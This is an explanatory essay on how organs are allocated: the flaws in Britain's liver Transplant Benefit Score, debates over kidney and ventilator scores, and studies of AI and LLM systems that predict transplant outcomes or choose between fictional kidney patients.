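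### When cancer appeared to lengthen life

The other fault was that changing a patient's record from "no cancer" to "cancer", and nothing else, could make the score predict that the patient would live longer without a transplant. That reduced the predicted benefit of a transplant and moved the patient down the list. For the first three years, apart from a pause during the pandemic, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score.

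The error probably came from the way the developers built the waiting-list model. They used separate equations for patients with and without cancer because the two groups' records came from different sources. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in those records may have been younger, or healthier in other ways. Each equation could describe its own group fairly well. The problem arose when the software put both groups in a single list, because a patient who developed a tumour moved to the equation that predicted a better outlook.

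A well-known model of pneumonia had a similar fault. It predicted that people with asthma were less likely to develop complications. This was true in the records, but only because doctors sent asthmatic patients to intensive care, where they got better treatment. A hospital that stopped sending them there because of the prediction would have taken away the treatment that made them do well. The developers noticed the problem before anyone used the model on patients. The British fault was harder to see because neither equation looked wrong by itself, and finding it required running the same patient through both.

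According to a comment under Narayanan and colleagues' essay, Raj and others defended the score in *The Lancet*, arguing that younger people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and do poorly after an early transplant because the cancer comes back. That might justify ranking some of them lower. But the argument concerns what happens after a transplant, so it can't explain why a tumour should improve a patient's chances without one.

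On 4 October 2022, NHS Blood and Transplant changed the weights in a revision meant to help cancer patients, but kept the five-year limit. It based its model of survival after transplantation on operations performed between 2006 and 2016, again split by whether the patient had cancer, and its statisticians ran 14 simulations to compare possible versions. Five months after the revision, *The Lancet* published a critical letter by Attia, Rowe and Harrison, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (2023). In April 2025 the patient organisations were still asking whether the revision had worked.

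### Sarah Meredith

In November 2023 the *Financial Times* reported the story of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions who needed a liver, which Narayanan and colleagues retell. Meredith found out by accident that the score existed and would determine her place in line. Her liver doctors didn't know even the basics of how it worked. When she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand.

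She came across an online calculator that works out the score from a patient's details, built by the surgeon and data scientist Ewen Harrison and his team. It showed her how much the score favoured older people. She could see this without following the statistics, because she only wanted to know how the formula scored one patient.

Meredith also learned that no doctor could override the score and that she could not appeal her rank. The National Appeals Panel deals with listing, not with the rank of patients already on the list. Her doctors could at most hope to use a liver from a donor whose heart had stopped, because hospitals choose who receives those. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the official review, calls these livers a lifeline for some patients whom the score disadvantages. PSC, or primary sclerosing cholangitis, is a disease that scars the bile ducts and is typically diagnosed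 in people's twenties or thirties.

Meredith's case is a problem for both sides of the argument about dignity. No person had judged her less deserving, so she had not suffered contempt. But nobody could give her reasons, and in that respect she was no better off than the candidates the Seattle committee refused. NHSBT could have fixed most of this while keeping the formula, by training her doctors to explain it and letting her check her own score.

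### Whether the score saved lives

The best argument for the scheme is that fewer people died waiting. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reports that deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years, and both the patient organisations and Narayanan and colleagues accept this. Livers shifted from younger patients to older ones, and death rates on the list evened out between age groups. A defender could reasonably call that fairer than the previous system, under which older patients were more likely to die waiting.

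The results of NHSBT's later monitoring are less clear. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. Within two years of joining, it was 12% to 14% before the scheme and has been 9% to 14% since. Survival in the first year after the operation did not change significantly, which suggests that moving livers to older patients did no obvious harm to surgical results.

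Critics mainly dispute the cause of the early fall. On the day Britain began using the score, it also began offering most of these livers nationally instead of region by region. Suppose Leeds has two patients who will die within a month without a transplant and Birmingham has none. Under the regional system, a liver donated near Birmingham would go to someone there who could have waited. A national list would send it to Leeds even if it ranked patients only by how ill they were. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the fall came from this change, a better measure of need, or both.

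Comparing deaths before and after March 2018 can't separate these explanations, because both changes happened at once. The simulation that led to the scheme compared ranking by need with ranking by benefit, and ranking by benefit did better. But if it counted years of life only up to five, as the score does, it would have missed most of what younger patients lose. Researchers could learn more by simulating a national list ranked by UKELD alone and counting whole lifetimes. If deaths turned out about the same, there would be little reason to prefer the more complicated score.

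### The official review

NHSBT began a formal review to decide whether to keep or change the scheme. In March 2025 the British Liver Trust, a charity, invited patients and their families to contribute through a survey (*Your voice matters*, 2025). The review's recommendations would go to NHSBT's medical director and senior managers, and the charity expected the final report by that summer.

A draft was circulating by September. PSC Support's response to it lists recommendations that would change the scheme a great deal:

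- Rank patients by need, using more than UKELD, and include quality of life where it can be measured.
- Stop using age as an unadjusted variable.
- Introduce an appeals process immediately.
- Provide a tool that calculates a patient's priority score.
- Bring cancer and the rarer conditions into one system, with standard extra points for certain diagnoses.
- Build a score that NHSBT can adjust quickly when evidence changes.

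The first of these abandons benefit as the target. In the earlier example, Britain would move towards choosing Ruth, who would die within a month, over Omar, who would gain more years. This would bring it closer to the American approach. The change is a choice between values rather than a technical repair, and it may be sensible, given that the present score mostly measures need anyway. Quality of life will be harder to address because, according to the draft, doctors lack validated tools for measuring it in these patients.

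Removing age from the formula would only partly help Leila. If she and Frank had identical blood results, the current formula would rank Frank first, while one without age would rank them equally. But the new formula still wouldn't count the extra decades she stands to gain. Narayanan and colleagues prefer either collecting longer-term data or adjusting the formula until the ages of recipients roughly match what society thinks is fair. They think dropping a sensitive variable usually achieves little, although they admit it is easier to defend to the public.

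Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review committee had finished and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation. Both sides of the dispute have been involved, since the committee's chair, Doug Thorburn, co-wrote the defenders' paper on the early results and Rowe co-wrote the critical letter in *The Lancet*. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025), the organisation's statisticians were already examining what effects the recommendations would have. But the ranking method that Mehew and colleagues described in 2026 was still the Transplant Benefit Score.

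Patients have some reason to doubt that the changes will come soon. PSC Support, citing the draft, notes that NHSBT had gone more than five years without making adjustments it had agreed to.

### Ten years of argument about kidneys

The American kidney formula took shape much more publicly. David Robinson, a visiting scientist at Cornell University, studied its redesign through official documents and interviews with ten experts, including the surgeon who chaired the committee behind it. According to Stanford HAI's summary of his account, the old system sometimes gave a young donor's kidney to an old patient with few years left, and an old donor's kidney to a young patient who would later need another. The waste was obvious, but correcting it meant favouring some patients over others.

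One objection came from a patient with polycystic kidney disease, an inherited condition that slowly destroys the kidneys. Healthy living had kept the patient's kidneys working for longer, so the patient was older by the time a transplant was needed, and a formula that favoured the young would penalise this. The argument supported the government's legal objection to using age so openly, and the final formula replaced some of the proposed age-matching with waiting time.

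American officials openly proposed to favour younger patients, and the public and lawyers fought over the proposal. The government's legal objection led to a different formula. In Britain, by contrast, the formula favoured older patients because of how many years of data its developers happened to have. Nobody had to defend this preference because it had never been proposed. British patients did have a chance to comment, and one group identified the exact problem, but the developers kept the five-year limit.

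Public debate can miss faults in an allocation system. Robinson observes that the kidney debate focused on fairness between groups and largely overlooked the boundaries of the areas within which organs were shared, even though waiting times differed as much as twentyfold between areas. The issue became prominent only after a lawsuit over lungs. Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a transplant, sued in 2017 because a lung donated just across the state line would have gone to a New Jersey resident who needed it less. The organisation running the system then replaced the old boundaries with circles around the donor's hospital.

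The debate over the kidney formula was also slow. Narayanan and colleagues recommend *Voices in the Code*, a book about the redesign, as evidence that public participation can uncover flaws and make a formula more legitimate, but they add that a far worse system stayed in place for the decade this took. Patients who needed a kidney in 2008 got no benefit from a better formula in 2014. A country could avoid some of this harm by adopting a reasonable formula early and requiring its operators to answer objections by a fixed date.

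### Scores for ventilators

During the COVID-19 pandemic, hospitals feared running out of ventilators, and there was no time for a decade of discussion. Many American states' emergency plans relied on an existing score, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA). It gives zero to four points for the condition of each of six systems: the lungs, blood clotting, the liver, the circulation, the brain and the kidneys. A higher total means a greater risk of death. Under many of the plans, it also meant a lower priority for a ventilator, because the patient seemed less likely to survive with one.

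Doctors devised SOFA in the 1990s to describe how organ failure develops in intensive care, not to choose between patients. Researchers later compared its predictions with hospital records and found that it overestimated the risk of death for Black patients relative to white patients. A triage plan that used it would therefore have wrongly given some Black patients the lowest priority.

Part of the reason is that SOFA judges the kidneys by creatinine, the same blood test that made MELD underestimate women's need. Long-standing kidney disease, which is more common among Black Americans, raises creatinine even when the kidneys are not failing suddenly. Suppose two patients with COVID-19 have the same chance of surviving on a ventilator, and each has five points from the other organs. One has healthy kidneys, which add no points. The other has had a creatinine of 3.6 for years, which brings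 the score to eight. If the plan gives first priority to scores below six, only the first patient gets it. Leaving creatinine out narrowed the racial gap in the predictions, but it also discards information about people whose kidneys have just failed.

SOFA was poor at predicting which patients on ventilators for COVID-19 pneumonia would survive, and age alone predicted better. But British doctors had avoided using age as a criterion for fear of breaking discrimination law. A planner in 2020 could choose a score that looked neutral but predicted badly, or a better predictor that was harder to defend in public. Most hospitals never had to ration ventilators by score, so the evidence comes largely from applying SOFA to past patients' records.

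### What outsiders could test, and how long repairs took

Those paper tests were possible because SOFA is a written rule. Researchers could score thousands of patients who had never been part of a triage decision, and compare Black and white patients with the same total. The Edinburgh researchers also scored their 1,808 patients under both the British and American systems, and found that only the British one favoured the old. Nobody can rerun the Seattle committee's choice among its five candidates with one fact changed, to see whether the businessman would still have been chosen if he had not been a churchgoer. Robitschek and colleagues could study San Francisco's committees only by having an LLM read a decade of social workers' notes.

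Outsiders can test a formula only if they have enough of it to run. In 2025 the patient organisations complained that the weight of each variable in the British score was still unclear, and asked for independent experts to review the calculation. A test can show that the formula ranks Frank above Leila, but not whether it should. Someone who gives priority to the patient nearest death may be content with that ranking.

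The British faults differ greatly in how long they lasted. On 11 September 2019 an untested change entered the liver software along with new kidney and pancreas schemes, and altered how many patients appeared on the list for each organ. NHSBT removed it after eight days. The cancer fault lasted from March 2018 to October 2022. Patients complained about the five-year limit in 2015, and it was still in the score when the review began ten years later. A software error like the one in 2019 produces lists that look wrong to the staff who use them every day, whereas a badly chosen target produces lists that look ordinary. The patients who lose by it are scattered among seven hospitals, and most don't know their scores.

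Changing an allocation rule to help some patients takes organs from others. If a revised score sends a liver to a 30-year-old, a 60-year-old who would have had it goes without. Officials can therefore expect complaints whatever they do, but they get fewer new ones if they delay. Outside pressure can overcome this incentive to delay. On 2 December 2026, NHSBT announced that children would get much higher priority for suitable hearts from adult donors, starting the following week (The News International, *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash*, 2026). Children had been waiting five times as long as adults because the old rule placed them behind adults whenever the donor was 16 or over, and doctors and families had campaigned against it. The campaigners' case was easier to make than Leila's because anyone could see from the rule that children came second.

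## How well AI systems predict transplant outcomes

AI is clearly better than surgeons at predicting whether a dying donor's heart will stop soon enough for the liver to be usable. It is slightly better than established formulas at predicting which patients will die waiting. Newer models are little better than decades-old statistical methods at predicting who will survive after a transplant. Nobody has yet shown that an AI system picks patients for the waiting list better than a committee does, although an AI committee in one study was right 92% of the time.

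### What accuracy leaves out

Suppose ten people receive livers and two of them die within a year. A prediction that all ten will survive the year is 80% accurate, but it doesn't help a surgeon identify the two who will die.

Now suppose a model gives the two patients who die risks of 60% and 20%. Of the eight survivors, it gives one a risk of 40%, one 30%, four 10%, and two 5%. If doctors count any risk above 50% as a prediction of death, the model is right about nine of the ten patients, so its accuracy is 90%.

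The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived. The example has 16 possible pairs of one patient who died and one who survived. Of the two who died, the patient with a 60% risk ranks above all eight survivors and the one with a 20% risk ranks above six, so the AUC is 14/16, or 0.875. Guessing scores 0.5, and so does predicting that everyone will live, because it ranks no patient above another.

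Calibration is how closely predicted risks match actual death rates. The ten risks add up to two deaths, and two people died, so this model is well calibrated on average. Halving every risk would leave the order and the AUC the same, but the risks would then add up to only one death. That wouldn't matter for a list ranked by urgency, which uses only the order, but it would matter for Britain's Transplant Benefit Score, which subtracts one prediction from another.

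### Whether a donor will die in time

When a donor is not brain-dead, doctors withdraw life support, and surgeons can recover the liver only after the heart has stopped. The liver gets too little blood in the meantime, so surgeons often reject it if death takes longer than 30 to 45 minutes. The surgical team has to prepare before anyone knows how long death will take. About half of these transplants do not go ahead, according to Stanford's *Machine-learning model improves liver transplant decision-making* (2025).

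*Development and validation of a machine-learning model to reduce futile procurements* (Yanagawa, Iwadoh and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on 1,616 donors at six American centres. The model uses information that surgeons also have, such as blood pressure, ventilator settings, and whether the donor still coughs or gags. In separate tests on 398 later donors and another 207 in 2024, its AUC for predicting death within 30 minutes was about 0.83 both times.

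Surgeons were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. The published error rates, scaled up to 1,000 donors, show where the difference came from:

| Per 1,000 donors | Surgeons | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Team prepares, but death comes too late | 195 | 78 |
| Death comes in time, but no team is ready | 155 | 167 |
| Correct prediction | 650 | 755 |

The model's only advantage is that it cuts wasted preparations by 60% (first row), which saves money, staff time and equipment. It doesn't directly produce more livers, since the model missed slightly more usable donors than the surgeons did. A hospital might use the saved time to attempt more of these donations, but the study didn't test that. Stanford reports that the team has since found an algorithm that is just as accurate and misses only about 10%.

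Of the 2,221 donors in the whole study, 927 died within 30 minutes. Always predicting that the donor would die too late for donation would have been right about 58% of the time, not far behind the surgeons, but a hospital that followed this rule would never recover a liver from these donors. Both the surgeons and the model did poorly on cases where surgeons disagreed with one another, with the surgeons right about 8% of the time and the model about 29%.

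Predicting when a donor will die allows an unusually fair comparison between people and a model. Unlike with declined livers, the outcome is known in every case, even when no team was ready. The prediction also doesn't involve weighing one patient against another, since a person or another system still has to decide who gets the liver.

Machines have also done well at estimating how much fat a donor liver contains, which surgeons usually judge by eye. *The applications of artificial intelligence in liver transplantation* (Borakati, Agilinko and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 196 studies. In one, with 192 donors, a model that used photographs and blood results was right 86% of the time and surgeons 73%. In another, on living donors, a model using ultrasound had an AUC of 0.97, against 0.91 for radiologists. Both studies were small, and surgeons may do better than 73%. *Machine Learning for Predicting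 12-Month Survival after Liver Transplantation* cites a precision of 86% for teams that judged livers by texture and colour.

Measuring fat in donor livers more accurately may not help patients much. Borakati and colleagues describe a study of 161 livers. Those in which AI found more fat were more likely to work poorly at first, but fat was not associated with how long the graft or the patient survived. Many hospitals can now also keep a donor liver working in a machine before the operation and measure its function directly.

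### Who will die waiting

MELD already predicts urgency better than clinicians do, so an AI system has to outperform MELD and its successors. One of the better-tested systems is GEMA-AI, a small neural network based on an ordinary formula called GEMA-Na. Both use the same four inputs: bilirubin, INR, sodium and, in place of creatinine, a better estimate of kidney function.

The network is more flexible than a simple formula, which gives each blood result a fixed weight. It can, for example, give bilirubin more weight in a patient whose kidneys are also failing. MELD 3.0 has two interactions of this kind, but its designers wrote them in by hand. The network's flexibility matters most for the sickest patients. *Improving Liver Organ Transplantation Allocation with Artificial Intelligence* (gutsandgrowth, 2025) quotes the GEMA-AI paper's explanation that risk climbs much faster once blood results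 reach extreme values.

*The gender-equity model for liver allocation built on artificial intelligence (GEMA-AI)* describes training the network on 5,762 British patients and testing it on 1,920 more in Britain and 1,638 in Australia. The c-statistic, a version of the AUC that accounts for when people die, was 0.766 for the formula and 0.781 for the network in Britain, and 0.774 and 0.793 in Australia. This means the network put one or two more out of every hundred pairs of patients in the right order. The gain was largest among Australian women, from 0.796 to 0.836. Among patients with at least one extreme blood result, only the network was well calibrated.

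The researchers estimate from past records that using the network would send 6.4% of livers to a different patient and prevent one in 59 deaths on the waiting list, or one in 13 among women. No country has tried allocating livers this way. In May 2026, *First validation of the gender-equity model for liver allocation* (Halupnik, Ten Eyck and colleagues, 2026) reported the first test on an American waiting list.

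A country that still uses MELD could get much of the benefit by switching to GEMA-Na, without any AI. *GEMA-Na and MELD 3.0 severity scores to address sex disparities* compares the two formulas on 3,606 Spanish patients listed for reasons other than a tumour. GEMA-Na scored 0.753 and MELD 3.0 scored 0.726. The 0.027 gap is larger than the 0.015 to 0.019 that the neural network later added in Britain and Australia. The patients were different, so the gains can't simply be added together, but changing the formula seems to have mattered at least as much as adding the network.

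Studies of other models have reported much larger improvements over MELD, with AUCs 0.05 to 0.16 higher, but Borakati and colleagues found that these studies were small or that nobody had tested the models on patients from outside the study. One Iranian team reported AUCs of 0.85 and 0.88 from 193 patients, only nine of whom died. Moving just one of those nine from the top of the risk ranking to the bottom would change the AUC by 0.11.

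Models built for one disease may be more useful. MELD can miss the dangers of primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile-duct disease. *Artificial Intelligence in Liver Transplantation* describes a model for these patients that outperformed the sodium-adjusted MELD by adding data such as inflammation markers, platelet count and previous bile-duct procedures. But for patients with liver cancer, two studies in Borakati and colleagues' review found that an older statistical method did about as well as machine learning.

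### Who will live after a transplant

Forecasting survival after the operation is harder. *Statistical methods versus machine learning techniques for donor-recipient matching in liver transplantation* (Guijo-Rubio, Briceño and colleagues, 2021) used eight kinds of model to predict whether a new liver would still be working after three months, one year, two years and five years. The data covered 39,189 American transplants, with 28 facts about each donor and recipient. A liver counted as failed if the patient died or needed another.

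| Model | Accuracy, 3 months | AUC, 3 months | AUC, 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 64.3% | 0.633 | 0.654 |
| Random forest | 68.5% | 0.618 | 0.644 |
| Support vector machine | 67.4% | 0.609 | 0.624 |
| Naive Bayes | 82.1% | 0.608 | 0.622 |
| Decision tree | 58.5% | 0.577 | 0.609 |
| Gradient boosting | 87.3% | 0.519 | 0.600 |
| Neural network | 90.5% | 0.535 | 0.599 |
| Nearest neighbours | 81.2% | 0.506 | 0.553 |
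| *Predict success for everyone* | *92.2%* | *0.500* | *0.500* |

The last row, calculated from the study's counts, shows the accuracy of predicting that every liver would work. At three months, 34,718 of the 37,646 livers with a known result were working, and no model was as accurate as that rule. The neural network came close because it predicted that almost every liver would work. It caught only about 3% of the livers that failed, so a surgeon choosing a model by accuracy would have picked one of the least useful. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts much as MELD does, had the best AUC at every time point, although its accuracy at three months was among the lowest.

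Even the best AUC here is poor. At five years, logistic regression would rank the wrong patient higher in about a third of pairs. Guijo-Rubio and colleagues blame the registry data, because hospitals record the same facts in different ways. Five-year survival also depends heavily on what happens after the operation, such as whether patients keep taking their drugs.

These models are old by the standards of AI, but newer ones have produced similar results. *A donor-recipient ranking model to optimize long-term survival post liver transplant* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two neural networks designed for survival data, DeepSurv and DeepHit, and the team's own tree-based model, DisCScore, on the records of 60,649 Americans. DisCScore had a C-index (another name for the c-statistic) of 0.858, and both neural networks had 0.848. Cox regression, a statistical method from 1972, had 0.841.

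All four numbers are surprisingly high. Borakati and colleagues describe an earlier study of 62,294 patients in the American registry, in which Cox regression scored 0.620 and a random forest 0.622. Cox regression, the older method, also rose from 0.62 to above 0.84, so the difference probably comes from the choice of data. Part of it may be that Tan and colleagues included how long the liver spent on ice. Guijo-Rubio and colleagues left this out because nobody knows it at the time of matching. Tan and colleagues say their model still needs testing on outside patients.

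The most encouraging result in Borakati and colleagues' review comes from a transformer, the type of network that LLMs use. It had an AUC of 0.807 for survival at one year and 0.722 at five years, and its developers tested it in Canada as well as the United States. But in the largest study of deaths in the first 90 days, which used national data from Canada, Britain and the United States, the best model was a form of logistic regression, with an AUC of at most 0.70. Single hospitals in Asia have reported AUCs of 0.90 and 0.94 for the same task, but a model can do very well at one hospital by learning that hospital's practices and then do badly elsewhere.

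This happened with a model that predicts whether a patient will return to heavy drinking, one of the questions committees find hardest. The model was built from 116 patients at ten centres, and its AUC was 0.93 on those patients but 0.69 on new ones. Even in the original group, it identified only 57% of those who returned to harmful drinking. A committee may well be no better, but the review gives no score for human judgement on the same patients. Guijo-Rubio and colleagues and Tan and colleagues likewise compared their models with other models and older scores, not with surgeons' forecasts.

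### An AI selection committee

An LLM can attempt a whole listing decision, not just a forecast. Researchers at Toronto's University Health Network built an AI selection committee and published the results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in April 2026. The committee's four LLM agents played a liver specialist, a surgeon, a cardiologist and a social worker. They read standardised case summaries that AI had prepared from the American transplant registry (Kolbinger and Kather, 2026, *Agentic AI for interdisciplinary clinical decision support in high-stakes care*). The committee then had to recommend or decline a transplant, depending on whether the operation was likely to improve the patient's survival at six months or one year.

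Across 8,412 cases, the committee correctly predicted six-month survival 94.9% of the time and one-year survival 92.0% of the time. It recognised 98.2% of absolute contraindications, which are conditions that rule out a transplant. UHN's *AI for Transplant Decision-Making* swaps the survival figures, giving 92% for six months and 95% for one year. York University's *Can AI reduce bias in liver transplant waitlists?* has them in the correct order, which matches Kolbinger and Kather and the account of the senior author's talk in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*.

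The AI committee may have been no more accurate than a rule that accepted every patient. All the real patients in the test had received a transplant, and most American recipients survive the first year (92% in Tan and colleagues' data). Accepting everyone would therefore have been right about 92% of the time at one year, the same as the committee. The rule would have done at least as well at six months, because everyone alive after a year was also alive after six months, so the committee's 94.9% may not beat it there either.

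The comparison is rough because Tan and colleagues studied transplants from 2009 to 2019, while the Toronto transplants took place between 2004 and 2023. Survival may have been lower in the earlier years. In Guijo-Rubio and colleagues' older data, only 85% of livers were working after a year, though the other 15% includes patients who survived but needed another liver. If 88% of the Toronto patients lived for a year, the AI committee would be four points ahead of the rule.

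Even if the AI committee were only as accurate as the rule of accepting everyone, its predictions might still be useful. Suppose 920 of 1,000 recipients survive the year. Accepting everyone is right 920 times but catches none of the 80 deaths. An AI that turned down 80 people, half of whom died, would also be right 920 times, correctly predicting 40 deaths and 880 survivals. The people it turned down would be about six times as likely to die as the average recipient, but a hospital that followed it would refuse 40 people who would have lived. Accuracy alone doesn't show which of these the Toronto system resembles, but its AUC or the share of deaths it caught would.

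Human committees had accepted every one of these patients, so the accuracy of accepting everyone is also the committees' accuracy. By this measure people and the AI were about equally accurate, and the study is not evidence that either chooses better.

UHN reports that the system's mistakes mostly involved cancer and complicated medical histories. According to Borakati and colleagues, who reviewed an early version of the study, the agents sometimes overlooked severe heart or lung disease, or that a patient had nobody to help at home. A human social worker who had met the family would be unlikely to miss that lack of help, but the AI social worker had only a summary of registry data.

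The Toronto team also checked for bias and judged the recommendations fair overall. But Kolbinger and Kather note that the system recommended transplants somewhat less often for women, Hispanic and multiracial patients, and people with bile-duct disease. The same was true for people from well-off areas and people with only a grade-school education, so simple prejudice doesn't explain the pattern.

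Newer LLMs may do better. The team had posted a first version by December 2024 (Hasjim, Azafar and Lee, 2024, *The AI Agent in the Room*), so the original results are at least two years old. Newer models may also do better than those in a much larger test on a related task. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models*, had ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 recommend treatment for 13,614 Koreans with liver cancer, and compared the answers with what doctors had done. The ASCO Post's *HCC* reports that the models gave suitable advice in straightforward early cases and that their advice differed more from doctors' decisions in late-stage disease. Those differences don't show whether the models or the doctors were wrong. Neither study tested how an LLM would choose between two patients who would both benefit from the same liver.

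### The patients nobody transplanted

The main weakness of the Toronto test is that human committees had already chosen the patients, and a better LLM would not fix this. Registry data can show that a committee accepted someone who soon died, but not that it refused someone who would have lived, even if an AI system would have accepted that person.

A machine might do the most good by spotting mistaken refusals. But a model trained and tested only on recipients who had gone six months without alcohol could not have discovered, as the French doctors did, that the wait was causing deaths. Researchers also cannot safely assume that refused patients resemble accepted ones with the same blood results, because a committee may have refused them for a reason the registry does not record.

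The Toronto team partly filled the gap with simulated patients, some of whom had conditions that automatically exclude a transplant. A rule that accepts everyone would fail this test completely, and a system that misses an exclusion written in the file is not fit to help a committee. With a score of 98.2%, the Toronto system would still overlook about 18 such patients in every 1,000.

But the right answer in these cases comes from existing medical rules, so the test can show only that the system applies those rules, not that the rules are good. If the researchers had included recent drinking among the automatic exclusions, the system would have been marked correct for rejecting patients like those the French doctors saved. The simulated cases are also easy. Committees spend their time on people who might or might not be fit enough, and researchers can't determine the true outcome for an invented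 patient like that.

The Toronto system was also meant to assess benefit, but it was tested on survival after transplantation, the same target that caused the error in the example of the imaginary machine with 1,000 livers.

### Trials on patients

Of the 196 studies that Borakati and colleagues found up to September 2026, 95.9% were retrospective, meaning they used existing records, and only 27 tested their models on an unrelated group of patients. One study was a randomised trial in which 62 patients received either the usual doses of tacrolimus, a drug that prevents rejection, or doses set by an algorithm. The algorithm kept drug levels closer to the target and shortened hospital stays by a third. That result is worthwhile for patients, but the trial did not test decisions about who gets a liver.

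No trial in the review measured whether patients live longer when AI helps decide who joins the waiting list, who ranks first or which organ to accept. The Stanford-led team followed 207 donors prospectively, but measured the quality of the predictions, not what happened to patients on the list. Kolbinger and Kather report that nobody has yet tested systems like the Toronto committee prospectively. UHN says its team is now evaluating the system at several centres in different countries.

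The donor model would be the easiest to test in a randomized trial. Some hospitals, chosen at random, could see its forecast before sending a team, and researchers could count the livers recovered and the patients who died waiting. Listing decisions are much harder to study because doctors would have to offer transplants to patients a committee wanted to refuse, as the French doctors did for one disease. If an AI system kept disagreeing with committees about the same kind of patient, that might give doctors a reason to try offering those patients transplants too.

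## How AI models and people weigh one patient against another

The Toronto test did not include the hardest kind of decision, which is choosing between two patients when there is only one organ. Researchers have since tested more than twenty LLMs on that choice, using fictional kidney patients. The models nearly always agree with the public when one patient has the better claim in every respect. They often disagree with the public when each patient has the better claim in some respects, but it is less clear that the models are wrong in those cases.

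### Fourteen pairs of patients

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared nine LLMs with people who had answered the same questions in earlier studies. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. According to the instructions, the operation almost always succeeds and whoever misses out will probably die within a year.

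In the first experiment, the patients differed in age, how much they drank before diagnosis, and number of dependent children. In nine of the 14 pairs, the patients differed in only one of these. For example, one pair was two 32-year-old non-drinkers, one with one child and the other with two. Each model went through all the pairs 60 times.

Like most people, the models preferred younger patients and lighter drinkers. They were less predictable about how many children a patient had. Most people favoured the patient with more children, but Claude 3.5 Haiku usually chose the one with fewer. The order of the patients may explain this, because the patient with fewer children came first in all three pairs that differed only in number of children. When the researchers swapped the order, Claude's usual choice changed in about five of the 14 pairs.

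People went against the majority in 17.3% of their answers, while the figures for the models ran from 0.2% for Llama to 6.2% for Claude. These are easy to misread as rates of disagreement with people. The detailed results show that each model's figure counts departures from its own usual answer, so a model that always chose the patient most people reject would score zero. (GPT-4o's published figure, 3.0%, doesn't match its detailed results, which give about 0.1%.)

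The comparison is also between many people and one model asked many times. One person who answered the same question 60 times might also give fairly consistent answers. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would use a single model repeatedly, so it matters whether that model's answers reflect the range of public views.

### When one attribute settles the case

The second experiment used eight kinds of patient. Each was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and was otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. The models chose one patient from each of the 28 possible pairs, as 289 people had done earlier. People generally cared more about age than about drinking, but they might still choose a 70-year-old over a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer.

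Some models hardly made such trade-offs and chose almost entirely on one attribute. The published win rates imply that both DeepSeek models chose the younger patient in about 96% of the pairs that differed in age, and that Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 chose the lighter drinker in 93% to 96% of the pairs that differed in drinking. Dickerson and colleagues exaggerate slightly when they describe Gemini and Llama as invariably choosing the lighter drinker. GPT-4o, which isn't in this group, did so 89% of the time, so the models differ only in degree.

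The models' priorities also depended on how the researchers asked. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku treated drinking as more important than age when they could see their earlier answers, and did the reverse when each question came in a fresh conversation. In fresh conversations, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 had no consistent preference between a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker in the same state of health. They picked whoever the question called Patient A, which no hospital could defend as a reason for giving someone a kidney.

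A third experiment used pairs of patients that earlier researchers had designed to be either easy or divisive. On the easy pairs, typically more than 90% of people chose the same patient, and the models chose that patient too. On several of the divisive pairs, most models chose the patient most people rejected. The models gave more weight to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours they could work afterwards, while people gave more weight to obesity and time spent waiting. People were sometimes willing to overlook a patient's serious crimes for the sake of dependent children, but the models often did not.

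In September 2026, Euronews' *Who deserves a transplant?* (2026) reported that chatbots make less nuanced choices than "human doctors" about who gets a kidney. The article almost certainly describes the study by Dickerson and colleagues that Fetzer (2026) had announced for Penn State University five days earlier in *Who gets the kidney?*, because both pieces describe the same kind of choice and the same findings. According to Fetzer, the human participants had "no specified medical training", so the study can't show how the models compare with doctors.

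### Tossing a coin

Dickerson and colleagues then repeated the 14 pairs with the added option of flipping a coin. People used it across most of the pairs. The models almost never did, except for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which still used it much less than people. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference to most models.

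Newer models do choose at random, at least when the patients differ only in whether they may be to blame for their illness. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. One of two kidney patients had smoked, drunk heavily or abused drugs, which can contribute to kidney failure, and had stopped after the diagnosis. A doctor said that this patient was unlikely to relapse and could expect to live as long as the other, so the only reason left to prefer the other was that the first might have caused their own illness.

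Most people (67.6%) gave the kidney to the patient without the bad habit, while about 29% chose at random and 3% chose the patient with the habit. The models chose at random 82.6% of the time. In a similar set of cases, though, the models and people rated patients almost equally responsible for their habits (4.43 and 4.42 on a five-point scale). The models considered it more unfair to decide on the basis of the habit, with an average rating of 5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for people.

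Hosseini and colleagues examined the written reasoning in 279 answers from five models where the model rated the patient highly responsible and still chose at random. In 97% of them, the reasoning acknowledged the responsibility and then set it aside on grounds of fairness. The stated reasons may not be what produced the answers, and the study used a fairly crude keyword search to sort them. Taken at face value, though, the random choice expresses a firm view that past behaviour shouldn't decide who lives, rather than the hesitation that was missing from the earlier study.

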